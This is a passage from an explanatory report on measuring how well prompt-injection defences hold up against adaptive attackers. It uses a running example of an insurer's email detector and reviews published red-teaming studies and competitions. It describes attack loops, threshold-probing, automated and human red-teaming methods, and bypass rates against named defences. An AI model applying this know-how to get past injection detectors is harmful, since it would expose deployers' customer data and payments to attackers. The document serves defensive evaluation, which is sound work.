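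### What zero successes prove

Suppose that the attackers fail in every one of n independent trials. If the true success rate were r, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − r)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 trials the bound is about 1%. A detector that this attacker beats in 1% of scenarios would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2.3%.

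The bound applies only to the attackers who took part in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, commented on a test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. The formula would put the bound at 0.05%, but he pointed out that these failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

The trials must also be independent, and attempts within one campaign are not. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on defences that used an output filter, a rule-based control that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. The attacks came from six campaigns, and in each one the attacker developed new attacks from earlier ones. If each campaign counts as one trial, zero successes in six trials leaves an upper bound of 39%. Reading the filter's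 code would give a reviewer better evidence.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

To calculate the rate, testers need to determine whether each attack succeeded. If the goal is a specific action, ordinary code can check for it. For example, Kurakin and colleagues count a success only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right inputs. Other goals require judgement, such as deciding whether an email that paraphrases a customer's medical history has disclosed it. Testers often use a language model, known as the grader, for these decisions.

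A grader has two error rates, which testers can measure by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader labels as successes. Specificity is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

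The formula works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning that it does better than guessing. The insurer's grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, so the observed 30% becomes (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 23.5%. This means the attackers actually succeeded in about 19 of the 80 scenarios. The grader recognised 18 of these and wrongly counted 6 of the 61 failures as successes.

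The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the testers only estimated the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the raw figure and those error rates. If the insurer's staff had checked the grader on 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the interval would run from about 11% to 37%.

This grader gives one verdict per scenario, on the attempt the specialists chose as their best. If it had judged all 100 attempts and the testers had counted any positive verdict, its false positives would have accumulated. A grader that wrongly flags one in ten failed attempts will almost certainly flag at least one if it judges 100 of them. Testers should therefore measure the grader's error rates on the same unit that they report.

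The error rates may also differ between attacks. With a specificity of 0.90, the grader would wrongly flag 10% of failed attacks, or about eight of the 80 static scenarios even if no attack had worked. It flagged only one, so that specificity cannot hold for the static test. A likely reason is that the detector blocked nearly all of the static messages, which gave the grader few chances to make a mistake, while the adaptive attacks produced many near misses. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against two systems equally often, 50% of the time, and the grader is right about 80% of responses from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several systems without justification,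 and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two systems that are nearly equal.

A grader can also miss the same failures as the control. Deep and colleagues scored leaks by searching responses for the exact secrets and for phrases from the system prompt, much as their output filter did. If the model had disclosed a secret in an altered form, both the filter and the scoring could have missed it. The count of zero leaks is therefore weak evidence that no secrets leaked in altered form.

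### Severity

A plain rate counts every success equally. Of the insurer's 24 observed successes, 5 ended with a whole customer record sent to an outsider, 10 with a false payment prepared, and 9 with only a visit to the attacker's web page. A severity-weighted rate gives each success a weight between 0 and 1, adds up the weights and divides by the number of scenarios. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for these outcomes, the insurer's rate is (5 + 5 + 0.9) ÷ 80, or about 14%.

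Deep and colleagues scored each response by what it revealed, giving 0.30 for each of three secrets and less for the assistant's name and for phrases from its instructions. In the campaign with 23 leaks, the highest score was 0.10, so none of the leaks revealed a secret. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes other researchers' proposal to score both the severity of each violation and how natural the attack looks.

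The weights depend on a judgement about harm, so someone who considered a false payment as bad as a stolen record would get 20% from the same test. A reviewer should therefore print the count for each kind of harm beside any weighted figure. The insurer's managers will probably find "a whole record in 5 of 80 scenarios" easier to act on than 14%.

### False positives and lost usefulness

A detector that blocked every message would have a bypass rate of zero, but the insurer could not use it. The review therefore also needs the false-positive rate, which is the number of harmless messages blocked divided by the total number of harmless messages.

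Even a low false positive rate can block many genuine emails. The assistant reads about 5,000 emails a week, or 50,000 in ten weeks. If the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, it holds back 500 genuine emails from customers and garages. At six minutes each, staff would spend 50 hours checking and releasing them. If ten of the 50,000 emails were attacks and the detector caught seven, staff would find about 71 harmless emails for every attack it held, and might well start releasing emails without reading them.

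Testers should measure the false-positive rate on a sample of the insurer's own mail, because claims letters are full of phrases such as "please send payment to" that a detector trained on general text could mistake for an injection. They should also run ordinary tasks with and without the detector and compare how many the assistant completes. If it completes 184 of 200 tasks without the detector and 178 with it, the detector lowers the completion rate by three percentage points. This drop includes any tasks lost to delays, which the false-positive rate doesn't count.

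Both the bypass rate and the false-positive rate depend on the detector's threshold, so the insurer would need new figures if it lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. The testers can find the new false-positive rate by scoring the same sample again, but they would have to repeat the adaptive test to find the new bypass rate, because the specialists wrote their old messages to score below 0.8 and would have written different ones to score below 0.6.

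### Why the rate is not a probability of breach

The 23.5% figure is the estimated share of 80 chosen scenarios in which certain specialists, who tried every scenario with up to 100 messages each, got past one control. The insurer's managers might mistake it for the chance that somebody will steal customer data through the assistant.

The choice of scenarios matters because real attackers do not spread their efforts evenly. Attacks succeeded in 6 of the 40 scenarios that started from an email (15%) and 18 of the 40 that started from a web page (45%). The weighted rate would be 18% if nine in ten attackers used email, but 45% if they all learned that web pages worked better and switched to them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the intended mix of goals, the attack conditions and exactly what counts as success before testing. The setting can matter even more than the goals. VentureBeat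 reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

To estimate the probability of a breach, the insurer would also need to know how many capable attackers will try in a year, what budgets they will have, and how often they will get past the remaining controls before anyone stops them. If m attackers try independently, and each has a chance b of getting past everything, then:

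probability of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − b)^m

The number of attackers a year, m, is hard to estimate. The insurer's log includes only attacks that a control or a person recognised, so it omits unnoticed attacks and people who have not yet tried. Reports from other insurers and estimates from specialists could help, but the result would be a wide range. If b were 2%, the chance of a breach in a year would be 2% with one attacker and 64% with fifty.

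## How is a defence tested against an adaptive attacker?

The insurer's 30% comes from one group of specialists working under one set of conditions. People with less information or more time would have produced a different figure. Testers therefore set the conditions in a written protocol before they begin, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results and readers can tell what kind of attacker the figure applies to.

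### The protocol

| Item | What the testers state | The insurer's detector test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | One sentence that the test could prove false | Specialists with 100 messages cannot get an injection past version 2.3 at threshold 0.8 |
| Goal | The harmful outcome in each scenario | Send out a customer record, prepare a false payment, or open the attacker's web page |
| Knowledge | What the attackers know about the defence | The detector's design, version and threshold |
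| Access | What they can write and what they can see | The text of an email or web page; the detector's score for it |
| Budget | The most they may spend | 100 messages per scenario |
| Stopping rule | When work on a scenario ends | At the first success or the hundredth message |
| Proof of success | The evidence that counts | The detector lets the text through and the replacement model does what the attacker wanted |

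Knowledge needs its own row because people use "adaptive" in two ways. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine-learning papers often apply the word to attackers who know about the defence, while security specialists apply it to attackers who refine their attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. A test can include one without the other. The paper tests its own method for hardening agents against automated attackers that could revise an injection about 250 times, but whose instructions contained nothing specific to the method. The results therefore apply to persistent attackers with no knowledge of the defence.

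Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With full access, attackers have the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. With scores only, they send inputs and receive the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. With outputs only, they see the final text or verdict. An outsider has at most the outputs of the insurer's rented model. But anyone who buys the detector can read its scores, so the testers get those scores too.

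Access affects how many queries an attack needs. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), an attacker who will tolerate an error of ε needs roughly 1/ε queries if the responses carry almost no information about success. If each response leaks even a small, fixed amount, the number grows only with log(1/ε), so reducing ε to a tenth adds a fixed number of queries instead of multiplying them by ten. A budget of 100 messages therefore means little unless the report also gives the access level.

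### The attack loop

Most adaptive attacks follow the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the system's response to each, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next ones. A useful score shows partial progress. If the insurer's detector gives one message 0.99 and another 0.85, both have failed, but the second is closer to the threshold of 0.8, so the attacker will work from that one.

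The loop takes four main forms. A **gradient-based** attack uses the model's weights to calculate which replacement tokens would make the attacker's chosen output more likely. It needs full access to the model, and it is unreliable on text because a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. It can also be slow. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known method, GCG, that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Agents are harder to attack this way because an attacker can't compute a gradient through a tool call. If a vendor reports only that gradient-based attacks failed, that is weak evidence that the defence works.

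With **reinforcement learning**, testers train an attacker model by rewarding it for inputs that score well. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs five tries per session, with the response and score after each, and ran 32 sessions for each test case. This method can work from outputs alone, but it needs many queries and a score the attacker can learn from. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that most randomly generated injections fail outright, so a reward of one for success and zero for failure teaches the attacker little. Rewarding signs of compliance is only a rough substitute, because a model that seems more likely to comply may still not make the right tool call. Progress can also be sudden. Against DataSentinel, Nasr and colleagues' attacker did badly at first, found a few inputs that partly worked, and then improved quickly, so testers who had stopped early would have thought the defence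 was strong.

In a **search guided by a language model**, one model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results. Nasr and colleagues had the first model write eight candidates at each step and the second score them from 1 to 10. They kept the best candidates of several different kinds so that the search did not settle on one kind too soon. The method needs only the system's outputs and a capable model, so it is practical for a deployer such as the insurer. But its results vary widely from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks.

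**Human red-teamers** write the attacks themselves and can use their knowledge of the setting. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. People are also expensive, differ in skill, and spread their effort unevenly across scenarios. The insurer could sensibly run the search on everything, repeat it after each update, and give its specialists the scenarios where the search failed.

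### What to tell the testers and what to switch off

Testers should be told how the defence works, even if the vendor would prefer them to start with no knowledge of it, as a real attacker would. They may have a week where an attacker has months, and they should not have to spend it working out the design. Security engineers have also assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on ciphers in 1883 that the attacker knows how the system works. The search by Nasr and colleagues got past MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice, in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with it. Kerckhoffs's rule lets the defender keep a key secret, so testers do not need a random key that the defender changes regularly, but they should have any default prompt that comes with a published tool.

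Testers should attack each control alone before they attack the full system. If the insurer's testers had attacked only the full system, and the tool-call checker had blocked every harmful action, they could not have told whether the detector was working. So they tested the detector on its own.

A test also needs a run without any control, to show how capable the attacker is. He and colleagues used the same automated search on several models before and after hardening them. The search's success rate fell from 17.5% of tasks to 2.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. The hardened Llama has the lower rate, but the search rarely succeeded on Llama even before hardening, so the GPT-OSS result is better evidence that the hardening works.

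The full system then needs its own test because the controls affect one another. A message that reads like a routine notice may get past the insurer's detector but be too mild to sway the hardened model, and the detector may catch a message forceful enough to sway the model. Testing each control separately cannot show whether a single message could get past the detector and also sway the model.

### What a short test misses

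*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives some idea of how much a test can miss when the attacker gets only one attempt. It has 21 scenarios. In one, a support assistant drafts replies to tickets, one of which comes from the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

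In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of contests against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. These figures come from the full paper; the abstract that Jain and colleagues posted on the conference site gives slightly higher ones. The table combines the results for all three defenders.

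| Rounds allowed | Contests with a success | Share of 945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% |

The share of successful attacks was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues had chosen to stop to limit computation. More rounds would probably have produced more successes.

An attacker with 15 rounds has more attempts and more to learn from. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only some could see their history. Attackers who could see it succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the others never succeeded, which is good evidence that learning from failures mattered. The benchmark may still exaggerate the difference between the first and last rounds, because its developers adjusted the scenarios to let attacks emerge over several rounds.

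Other details of the set-up also changed the results. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. In a separate competition, participants wrote their own defensive code around one shared model, and attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defenders. A vendor's figure for a model tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how well a product containing it resists attack. The insurer's assistant starts afresh with each task, so its testers should reset it between attempts.

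Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests. In one scenario, the defender is a merchant in a game and must not give goods away. Opus failed in all five attempts to get free goods from Gemini, but succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts in a later experiment.

### Checking the successes by hand

Automated attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without beating the defence. In one test of StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker choose both the phrase that the model had to print and the text around it. The attacker learned to repeat one string many times, which scored well because language models tend to continue a repetition. The score was therefore not a useful measure of StruQ's effectiveness. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

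Scoring rules written in ordinary code also produce both false successes and missed ones. One of Jain and colleagues' scenarios counted a success whenever a code reviewer approved a vulnerable program, even if the approved version had been repaired. Another could miss a leaked email address because its filter for refusals matched a word in the address. A broader rule for detecting forbidden output raised the total from 108 successes to 152, and excluding approvals of apparently repaired code reduced it to 141. Testers should therefore read all the attacks scored as successes and a sample of those scored as failures.

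A faulty check can also end a contest too soon. In 13 of the 945 contests, the attack stopped early because of an event that did not count as a success under the final rule. If all 13 attackers had gone on to succeed, there would have been 121 successes instead of 108.

### Many successes from a few ideas

A tester may collect thousands of successful attacks that use only a few methods. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two automated tools that developers can use to collect attacks for adversarial training. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working prompt injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to retrain a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The strongest attack succeeded on 19 of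 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 of 40 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups, which used a different model or training method, but only by one and two tasks out of 40. In the third, it produced the stronger defence by one task. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers had also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one.

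He and colleagues think repetition is the likely cause. Rewarding a tool for each success favours reusing a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

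To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then measured how well the list accounted for unseen attacks. This measure stopped improving early for both tools, although they kept collecting injections. It rose much further with He and colleagues' own tool, which receives an extra reward for a new strategy. The measure relies on a language model's judgement and on one family of unseen attacks, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

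Getting an attacker to produce varied attacks was already a known problem. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker rewarded for the variety of its attacks as well as their success, and includes sample attacks because variety is hard to measure.

Counts of distinct attacks call for the same caution. Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best model alone. But they removed only exact duplicates, and each combined figure is the sum of the three models' separate counts. The increase could therefore come entirely from running three times as many contests.

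A reviewer should ask for successful attacks to be grouped by strategy. The insurer's testers sort their 24 successes into five strategies, one of which accounts for 14. Retraining the detector on all 24 might stop that strategy and leave the other four working.

### How large should the budget be?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. If an attack fails only because the tester ran out of money, someone with more money may succeed. They accept that some protections, such as encryption, can safely depend on calculations that nobody has the means to carry out, but they do not extend this to a defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in a day.

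The case for a limited budget is that real attackers take a risk each time they try. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every call to a live system gives its operator another chance to notice the attack and step in. Beside the ordinary success rate they report a second one, in which a success counts for less if it took more calls:

value of a success = 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

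Here K is the number of calls after the first, and N is the most that the attack may make. Menon and Cheng chose the value 0.2 and did not test how often monitoring would catch such attacks. Dividing by N is also a problem when attacks have different limits. In their results, an attack with a limit of 20 steps lost 20% of its score on every model, while one with a limit of 250 lost only about 15%.

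Their argument also applies only to calls that the operator can see. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the detector needs to send the insurer only the best message. A test report should therefore list private practice and live attempts separately. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attack research, similarly separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling the model's answers, and records queries, elapsed time and computing operations for each.

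Limits on the attacker also matter when a buyer compares products. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same task and planted text, because the comparison would be unfair if one defence faced a stronger attack. That works for static attacks, but an adaptive attacker will write different messages for each defence, so a fair comparison gives the attacker the same budget, access and knowledge against each one. To compare attacks, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots each attack's success rate against the number of tokens it uses.

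A curve of success against budget is useful to both sides of the dispute. An insurance manager worried about an occasional fraudster can use the specialists' 7.5% success rate within 10 messages, while one who expects organised criminals needs the 30% rate within 100 messages, where the curve was still rising.

A curve that levels off is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have run out of ideas. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet human attackers got past the defence in every scenario that both attempted. Reports should therefore give each kind of attacker its own curve. Each query also takes a person far longer than it takes a program, so the human curve should include hours spent.

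### What to ask of a vendor's test report

At a minimum, a reviewer should expect the report to include:

- the claim under test, with the product's version and settings and the other controls that were running
- the scenarios and the attacker's goals, and how the testers chose them
- what the attackers knew about the defence and what they could see of its responses
- results from an automated adaptive attack and from skilled people, both with details of the defence
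- the budget for private practice and for live attempts, and the stopping rule
- the number of scenarios with a success at several budgets, beside the same figures with the control switched off
- the rule for counting a success, and who checked the results by hand
- the successes grouped by strategy
- the false-positive rate at the threshold used in the attack test

At the insurer's request, the detector's maker sends its two-page report, in which it states that version 2.3 blocked 99% of 12,000 attacks. The maker confirms that it chose all the attacks before testing and did not sort them by strategy. The reviewer records the result in the inventory as a static test and relies on the specialists' 80 scenarios for the residual bypass rate.

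## How often do adaptive attacks succeed?

In published tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded in almost every scenario against some systems and in none against others. The success rate depends on the model, the defence and, to a large extent, the attacker. Most of the evidence is about prompt injection, which the best models of 2026 resist far better than those of 2025 did.

### Twelve defences in October 2025

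Until autumn 2025, developers mostly tested their defences with static attacks or weak automated ones, and many reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues then attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences it broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. The paper has since appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference.

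For eight of the defences, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent with tools for chat, travel and office work reads text that contains an injection. They first ran one of AgentDojo's own static attacks, then their automated search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the eight, with two different models running the agent. The last column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed.

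| Defence | Family | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
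| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden canary | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The search succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 99% success rate with spotlighting means the defence stopped the attack in one of the 80 scenarios. PIGuard did best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. A detector that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some injections, so part of PIGuard's advantage may come from blocking too much.

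The headline attack success rate of 95% or more against both prompt-wording defences does not apply to GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. The choice of 80 scenarios can't explain a drop that large, although the search's results also vary between runs. Spotlighting may help some models and not others, so a deployer would have to test it on its own model.

The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to ignore injections. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks. The search reached a 96% success rate, compared with 100% against the original Llama. The training did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

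Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defences on other benchmarks. Circuit Breakers and RPO defend against jailbreaks. RPO does this by using a program to search for protective wording to add to the prompt. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 100% of cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% against RPO. Against DataSentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model perform a different task from the user's. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

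People did better than the search, and collectively they succeeded in every scenario that both attempted. Most of their individual attempts still failed, and some defences made them fail more often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Participants still found 69 injections that worked against MELON across all the models.

These rates are for single defences, so they do not show how a combination like the insurer's would perform. The benchmarks also differ, so the rates for DataSentinel and RPO, for example, cannot be compared. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work, which is a sensible way to find out whether a defence can be broken but not to rank defences. The team also left out rule-based systems that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text.

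### The gap between static and adaptive results

With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence running. A vendor that tested its detector this way could truthfully report that no attack got through, but the result would have been the same with the detector switched off. Static results can also hide differences between defences. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the adaptive search succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard and 89% against MELON.

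The gap between the success rates of static and adaptive attacks varies a great deal. For the seven defences in the table, the average success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 17% to 90% when the attacker could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller rise on two small models. The paper tests each defence against several static attacks and six adaptive ones, and records the highest success rate for each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these highest rates rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

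Even those increases are hard to interpret. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computation, ran the adaptive ones on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. The selection may therefore explain some of the rise, though a stronger attacker might have produced a larger one. Jain and colleagues used the same scenarios throughout their contests, and the success rate rose by about 11 percentage points between the first round and the last.

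All three studies found that static tests understate what an adaptive attacker can do. The size of the gap differed too much between studies for a reviewer to estimate the residual bypass rate by scaling up a static result.

### People against thirteen models

In the last quarter of 2025, the security firm Gray Swan held a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, including some whose models were targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its reply to the user showed no sign of that action.

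About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded was much higher, at 13 of 37 (35%) for Opus and all 37 for Gemini.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for its reply. The 16% figure is more useful to an insurer, which would count a stolen customer record as a loss even if the assistant mentioned the theft afterwards.

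Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Their participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. Most of the models also ran with reasoning mode off. But a true upper bound would need the best possible attackers, and the participants ranged from experts to beginners. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate until the end, although many were in scenarios where somebody had already succeeded.

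After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% against Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had beaten Opus were by far the most effective against other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Testers who want to reuse recorded attacks should therefore start with ones that have beaten a strong model.

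By autumn 2026, recorded attacks from the competition had almost stopped working on the newest models. According to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives a success rate below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming is close to saturation, meaning it no longer finds much.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants wrote these attacks against older models, so for Argon they are static attacks. The same people might do much better if they could try new attacks on Argon and see its responses. Gray Swan also gave each company the attacks on its own models for robustness research, and developers may have trained newer models on them. The figure of under 1% is good evidence that Argon resists known attacks, but weak evidence about new ones.

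### Automated attackers overtake people

In 2025, people found attacks that the best automated search missed. OpenAI reported the opposite in summer 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. The training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which it and several defending models trained against each other. In each round, GPT-Red receives a task, a place where it can write and a harmful goal. It tries drafts on a defender, revises them and submits one. Automated checks reject the submission if it changes anything a realistic attacker could not reach. GPT-Red then earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As each side improves, it gives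 the other harder problems to train on.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, which differed from its training scenarios. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the humans. These results are another reason to doubt that the competition's attack success rates were an upper bound.

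A separate experiment also suggests that revision matters. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries and compared independent attempts with attempts that built on earlier ones. Building on earlier attempts worked better, especially when the attacker had many queries.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model against prompt injection. A later test with GPT-Red would not be independent evidence of that robustness, because GPT-5.6 has learned from GPT-Red's attacks. Some attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison that Schneier cites, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

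Not all automated attacks have improved in this way. In discussing gradient-based methods, Kurakin and colleagues cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) for the finding that optimisation-based attacks are less effective on larger and more recent models. This is compatible with GPT-Red's results, because GPT-Red is a capable language model that plans and rewrites its attacks. The finding gives reviewers another reason to discount a vendor's report when its only evidence is that gradient-based attacks failed.

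Outsiders cannot easily check most of these claims. Kurakin and colleagues found that the developers of adaptive attacks rarely release their code or attacker models, out of legitimate concern about misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker they could find was Prompt Siren, from Facebook Research. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Sixteen agents against Gemini 4 Argon

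In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues published the most detailed recent evidence on how attacker and defender strength interact. They used Gemini to invent 249 tools in 53 areas of life and to build 100 scenarios from them. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the last booking tool's output and tries to make the agent record blood pressure readings in an unrelated health application.

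The attacker is a group of 16 agents that run on the same model and work in eight pairs. Each pair starts with a different strategy from a prepared list, and each agent may test 20 candidates, for a total of 320 queries. After every test, the agent receives a score and a record of what the defender did. Agents can also look up the best candidates so far and leave notes for one another. The search ends at the first full success or when the queries run out.

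The table shows attack resistance, so higher is better. The defenders could reason before acting, but the attackers could not see that reasoning.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
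| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust defender, but its own agents still beat it 34% of the time at the full budget (95% interval about 25% to 44%). Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in only 1% of scenarios. These models do well on ordinary benchmarks, so a lack of general ability does not explain their low resistance. Dziemian and colleagues had also found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance, and that link could easily be due to chance.

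In the main comparison, none of the three weaker Gemini attackers beat Argon within 150 queries. No successes in 100 scenarios puts the upper bound on an attacker's success rate at about 3%, so Argon's 13 successes are clearly more. Weaker attackers did sometimes succeed in a second set of results, where Argon's resistance was 99.1% against 3.8 Flash and about 97% against Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. When 3.8 Flash could read Argon's reasoning, resistance fell from 100% to 92%, which is a good reason for deployers not to show a model's reasoning to outsiders.

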